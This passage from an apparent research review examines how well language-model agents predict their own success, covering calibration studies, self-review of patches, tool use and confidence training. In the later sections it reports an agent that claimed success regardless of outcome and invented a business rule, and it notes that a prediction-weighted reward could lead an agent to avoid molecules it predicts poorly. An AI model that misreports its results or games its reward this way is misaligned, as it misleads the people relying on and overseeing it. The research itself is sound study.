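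Tests of the filter used household tasks and simple science experiments, both simulated in text. With Gemma-4-26B, filtering raised the success rate by an average of 2.24 percentage points on the household tasks and 3.33 on the experiments, compared with showing every forecast. Filtering also beat showing every forecast when the model was the stronger GPT-5.4-mini, but it beat having no simulator in only two of four settings. In one of those two, GPT-5.4-mini completed 49% of tasks with no simulator, 43% with every forecast and 51% with filtered forecasts. The tests included only 134 household tasks and 90 experiments, so differences this small could be due to chance.

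More accurate forecasts did not improve success much either. In the science simulation, clearing the system's records at the start of each episode cut the share of exactly correct forecasts from 52% to 21%. In a similar test of planning, clearing the records before each task lowered the success rate by only 1.1 points. Zhang and colleagues point out that a wrong forecast matters only if it leads to a harmful action that the agent can't correct.

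### Training agents to predict the results of their actions

Developers can also train the agent itself to predict. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that training agents to predict what happens next, before the usual training on tasks, improved their performance on seven benchmarks. Ni and colleagues found a similar benefit in Diplomacy. They trained a policy to copy the orders from 1,000 successful games, and it succeeded 47.5% of the time. When the policy started from a model that had already learned to predict boards from 20,000 transitions, its success rate was 55.0%, and with 320,000 transitions it was 59.5%. These results show that learning to predict is useful preparation, but they do not show that the agents stopped choosing overrated actions.

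Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, make prediction part of the reward. Their agent designs molecules and must predict each one's properties before a program evaluates it. The reward for each step is

(1 − α) × score + α × (1 − prediction error),

where α sets how much prediction counts. With 3,000 evaluations, the agent's ten best molecules scored 4.26 on average, compared with 4.18 for the best rival method, although results varied between runs by more than that.

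Because the agent chooses which molecules to predict, this reward could make it avoid molecules it predicts poorly. With α = 0.3, a familiar molecule with a score of 0.60 and a prediction error of 0.05 gives a reward of 0.705. An unfamiliar one with a higher score of 0.65 but an error of 0.40 gives 0.635. Li and colleagues' method also keeps a varied population of molecules, which may offset this effect.

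### Asking the user

Sometimes an agent can't predict whether an action will help because it doesn't know exactly what the user wants. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys agents that respond to uncertainty by declining to answer, working out where the uncertainty comes from, or asking questions.

An agent with a single confidence score can't easily tell how to respond when the score is low, since the task may be hard or the request may be unclear. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) therefore has the agent state at each step both its confidence in the action and a score from 0 to 1 for how incomplete the request seems. If the incompleteness score is at least 0.5, the agent asks for clarification.

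Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in two benchmarks, one for household chores and one for online shopping. For example, "put a mug somewhere" doesn't specify where. The measure of success was F1, which combines precision, the share of the agent's questions that concerned incomplete tasks, with recall, the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

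Using two numbers instead of a single confidence score raised F1 on household tasks by 73%, averaged over five models, but the models differed widely. GPT-5.1 asked about 48% of the incomplete household tasks, and 94% of its questions were justified. In the shopping benchmark, it asked about only 10% of the incomplete tasks, and 27% of its questions were justified, which is worse than asking at random. GLM-4.7 asked about 83% of the incomplete shopping tasks, and 69% of its questions were justified.

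Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 cut the share of incomplete household tasks that GPT-5.1 asked about from 48% to 4%. In both benchmarks, a justified question immediately revealed the full request, but a real user might give a vague answer or get tired of being asked.

The better questions did not lead to more completed tasks. Across all five of Matsnev's benchmarks, including three with no details removed, the average success rate was 28.6% with a single confidence score and 27.0% with two numbers. In some failed attempts, the agent spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do next.

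## How well language-model agents predict their own success

An agent that could foresee its own failures could stop early or hand the task to a person. Its confidence can be about an answer, a step or a whole run. A flight-booking agent might be 95% confident that a flight leaves at 9:10, 90% confident that its next click will open the right page, and 60% confident that the user will end up with the right ticket. Most research on language models' confidence concerns single answers, but the decision to let an agent carry on depends on how likely the whole run is to succeed.

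### Why calibrated steps can give a miscalibrated run

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that multiplying the confidence in each step can give the wrong chance of success for a whole run, even when each confidence is perfectly calibrated. Suppose a run has two steps, both must succeed, and each does so half the time. A calibrated confidence is then 50% for each step, and the product is 25%. But if both steps succeed whenever the same coin toss lands heads, the run succeeds 50% of the time, and if the first step needs heads and the second needs tails, the run never succeeds.

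For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂ and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes,

chance that both succeed = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two steps each succeed 90% of the time, multiplying their success rates predicts that both will succeed 81% of the time, but a correlation of 0.5 between their outcomes raises the true figure to 85.5%. The possible range is much wider over more steps. A run of 20 such steps succeeds 12% of the time if the steps are independent, 90% if all the failures fall in the same runs, and 0% if the failures are spread so that every run contains at least one.

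These figures assume that no later step can repair a failed one. Agents often retry failed commands, so their confidence in each step is even worse at predicting whether the whole run will succeed.

Lin and colleagues measured the correlation between errors at different steps in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a limit of 50 steps per run. The simulator includes a planner that calculates how many moves remain, so they counted a step as wrong if it increased that number. The small open model Qwen3.5-9B had a 62% chance of completing 20 steps without a wrong one, whereas multiplying the success rates of the individual steps, which treats steps as independent, gave 49%. Over 50 steps, the figures were 27% and 14%.

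Positive correlation like this makes the product of stated confidences too low. When the product is too high, overconfidence about the individual steps is the more likely cause. In a separate test with chains of four questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.16–0.20 for single answers and 0.36–0.53 for the product over a whole chain. In the one condition with a measurable correlation, overconfidence about the answers contributed about ten times as much to the error as the correlation did.

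### Confidence late in a run

The agents in ALFWorld also stated at every step how likely the whole run was to succeed. The last two columns of this table give the difference, in percentage points, between the average stated probability and the actual success rate of the runs that reached that step. Positive values mean the agents were overconfident.

| Model | Runs that succeeded | Steps 1–10 | Steps 41–50 |
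|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | −12 | +42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% | +30 | +83 |

Successful runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going at step 41 will fail. The agents did not lower their forecasts of success enough to reflect this. However, they were underconfident in individual steps, by 31 points for Qwen over the last ten steps.

Averaging calibration error over all steps can hide large errors at late steps. In another test, Qwen2.5-32B answered 300 questions by searching for articles, with at most six steps per question. It was 17 percentage points underconfident at the first step and 32 points overconfident at the sixth, though only 15 runs reached the sixth step. The expected calibration error (ECE) for all steps together was 0.125. Recalibrating on all steps together reduced it to 0.028 but left the errors at late steps almost unchanged.

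Lin and colleagues then compared stated confidence with a forecast based only on the number of steps taken so far. They scored each by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, for which guessing gives 0.5. In ALFWorld, the step-count forecast scored 0.76 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, while stated confidence scored 0.53 and 0.29. Llama's score below 0.5 means that its confidence tended to be higher in runs that failed.

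On the search questions, Qwen2.5-32B's confidence scored 0.59 and the step count scored 0.56, a difference too small to mean much. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only frontier model in the study, answered the same questions in under three steps on average. Its confidence ranked runs better than the step count did, but the model was overconfident at every step. The results for long runs come only from small open models.

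A warning may also come too late to help. In ALFWorld runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth for Llama, and both models stated about 85% confidence in that action. The agents later regained the lost progress in about 60% of these runs, but only 10% of Qwen's and 8% of Llama's succeeded, because the detour had used up too many steps.

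*Last Step Matters* (2026) found similar overconfidence in long web-browsing tasks. Halfway through a run, the agents' mean confidence was 77%, but only 31% of runs succeeded. The researchers asked for confidence in three ways, and all three predicted failure poorly until near the end of a run.

### Before, during and after writing a patch

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems whose solutions change 107 lines of code on average. One copy of a model worked on each task, and another copy estimated the chance of success. The second copy could read the code but not run it.

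| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Estimate before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After seeing the patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After looking for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

The agents' estimates of their own success fell as they worked, and Claude's ended up below its true success rate. Confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, which suggests that the drop did not come from growing insight into the task.

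The estimates were also poor at separating good patches from bad ones. Before the models started work, the AUROC was 0.62 for GPT, 0.53 for Gemini and 0.64 for Claude. After they had seen the patch, it was 0.58, 0.51 and 0.55. All three did slightly better with less information, but the 95% intervals for GPT ran from 0.50 to 0.75 before and from 0.46 to 0.70 after. With only 22 to 35 successes per model, the study is too small to establish that seeing the patch made the estimates worse.

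Seeing a plausible patch may make an agent overconfident. In one case, the task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimated chance of success before the work began was 45%, because the agent would have to know the exact name of an option in another program. After seeing a plausible patch, the copy of the agent reviewing it raised the estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

Kaddour and colleagues also told the reviewing copy to look for bugs before giving its estimate. This reduced ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell almost equally on patches that worked (11 points) and patches that failed (12 points), and a simple statistical recalibration reduced its ECE much further, to 0.01. The other two models lowered their estimates more on failed patches than on working ones, by 18 points compared with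 5 for Gemini and 16 compared with 8 for Claude, but neither difference was statistically significant. Searching for bugs also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

Newer models have since replaced all three, but tests of newer models on other kinds of task still find overconfidence. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models for their chance of solving command-line tasks before they started. GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, overestimating its chance of success by 13 and 15 points on two benchmarks. The much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was the most overconfident, by 38 and 41 points. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) had eight models judge their own performance in physical tasks before, during and after the work. All eight were more accurate afterwards than beforehand, but their later judgements were still generally too high.

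Agents aren't optimistic about everything. According to *your agents are not time aware*, coding agents consistently overestimate how long their work will take.

### Whether self-selection explains the overconfidence

An agent that revises a patch until it looks right is selecting for patches that pass its own review, including wrong ones, much as the Diplomacy agent selected orders that its simulator overrated. Suppose 30% of an agent's drafts are correct, and its review passes 90% of the correct drafts and 30% of the wrong ones. If it keeps drafting until one passes, 56% of its finished patches are correct. Repeating the same review then passes every patch, because each has already passed that review. If the agent treats the second pass as independent evidence, its confidence rises from 56% to 79%, but the share of correct patches stays at 56%.

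This can't explain the estimates that the models made before any patch existed. GPT's were too high by 35 points, Gemini's by 77 and Claude's by 37. After the models saw the finished patch, their estimates were too high by 39, 55 and 34 points respectively, so seeing it reduced Gemini's overconfidence but made little difference to that of the other two.

The choice of tasks may have contributed to the overconfidence. Leading models solve only 23–44% of SWE-bench Pro tasks, so a model whose estimates were accurate for easier, everyday requests would overestimate its success on them. The study doesn't separate this effect from a general tendency to overestimate.

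Kaddour and colleagues also had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches on 25 tasks. Both models rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's. On average, GPT gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91% and its own 72%. GPT's higher ratings for its own patches may therefore reflect better patches rather than favouritism, and GPT did solve more of the full 100 tasks.

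Both models were also overconfident about patches they had no part in choosing, which is further evidence against self-selection as the main cause. However, the test was small, and it doesn't remove selection entirely, since a wrong patch that looks right to one model may also look right to the other.

Another possible cause is that, as Kaddour and colleagues observed, an ordinary model reviewer noted a patch's good features and rarely tried to show that it was wrong. In one case, a patch that ultimately failed added a missing identifier to a list of fields in a library catalogue. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85% chance of success, while a reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that a later function would still leave the identifier out.

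### How tools change confidence

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared web search with a code interpreter, which runs programs a model writes. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with no tool, with a tool the prompt told it to use, and after training in tool use. The table gives the model's average confidence on questions it got wrong in all three conditions.

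| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| HotpotQA | Search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | Code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | Code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Search raised the model's confidence in wrong answers, and the code interpreter lowered it. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A faulty program often stops with an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question. Even with the code interpreter, the model was still at least 87% confident in its wrong answers.

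A program can also run without errors and still do the wrong thing. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) tested an agent on business tasks that it carried out by writing code. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not it had succeeded. Malformed data and wrong field names produced errors that it could see, but mistakes about the business itself usually didn't. In one case, the agent made up a rule that damaged LED boards should be stored in the fridge and wrote working code based on it.

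In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) had agents use specialist models for scientific tasks, such as estimating galaxies' redshifts from images, and predict their own scores. The agents overestimated their scores on average, but less when the instructions included a full recipe for the task.

Asking the agents more firmly to verify their work raised the share of runs that checked answers against reference data only from 19% to 22%, and about three quarters of runs checked only the format. When Wiedmann and colleagues supplied a tool that scored answers against the correct solution, the share of runs with a real check roughly tripled and the overestimates shrank sharply. In ordinary use the correct solution isn't available, so an agent would have to rely on weaker checks, such as a set of examples with known answers.

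### Training confidence on outcomes

Developers with access to a model's internal activity can use it to predict whether the model will succeed. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) did this for small open models as the models worked, and their predictions were more accurate than those from methods based on the models' output.

The alternative is to train the stated confidence itself. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had Qwen2.5-7B state at each step the probability c that its run would succeed. Once the outcome Y was known, 1 for success and 0 for failure, each step earned

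reward for confidence = 1 − (c − Y)².

An honest forecast maximizes the expected reward. If the true chance of success is 20%, stating 20% gives an average reward of 0.84, while stating 80% gives 0.48.

In ALFWorld, four versions of this training cut the expected calibration error (ECE) over all steps from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the agent still succeeded in about 20% of runs. Much of the improvement came from the agent learning to be less confident overall. Its mean confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the share of steps that belonged to successful runs, which was only about 6% because failed runs last longer.

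The agent also became somewhat better at telling successes from failures. Over the first three steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the success rate rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. But over all steps, the step count alone still distinguished successes from failures at least as well as the trained confidence did.

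Hathidara then compared attempts at the same task and found no detectable improvement. The agent had learned to recognize earlier which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a given task would fail. An agent like this could use its confidence to decide which tasks to hand over to a person. Its confidence would be much less useful for choosing between two plans for the same task, where it may favour a plan because it has overrated it.

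Hathidara repeated the training in TextWorld, a set of text adventure games, where the agent did become better at comparing attempts over the first few steps. Because the agent was trained again for these games, the result doesn't show that confidence learned in one environment works in another. A third test, in simulated online shopping, was inconclusive because the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of runs.

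Xuan and colleagues tested whether trained confidence carries over. Their first attempt showed that rewarding calibration can reduce accuracy. They gave an agent 1 for a correct answer and subtracted (c − Y)², where c is the agent's confidence and Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. At zero confidence, a wrong answer therefore earned as much as a correct one. On Natural Questions, this reward cut the 3B model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.53 to 0.09, partly because accuracy fell from 43% to 22%.

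With a revised reward that gave every correct answer at least 1 and every wrong answer at most 0, accuracy rose slightly, to 46%, and the expected calibration error (ECE) fell less, to 0.30. The agents had trained with a search engine limited to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. On new questions with the same search engine, the revised training cut the ECE from 0.61 to 0.19 for the 3B model and from 0.44 to 0.15 for a 7B model. Calibration also improved when the agents used live web search without further training. Both tests used short factual questions, which are much easier to check than the long tasks on which agents are most overconfident.
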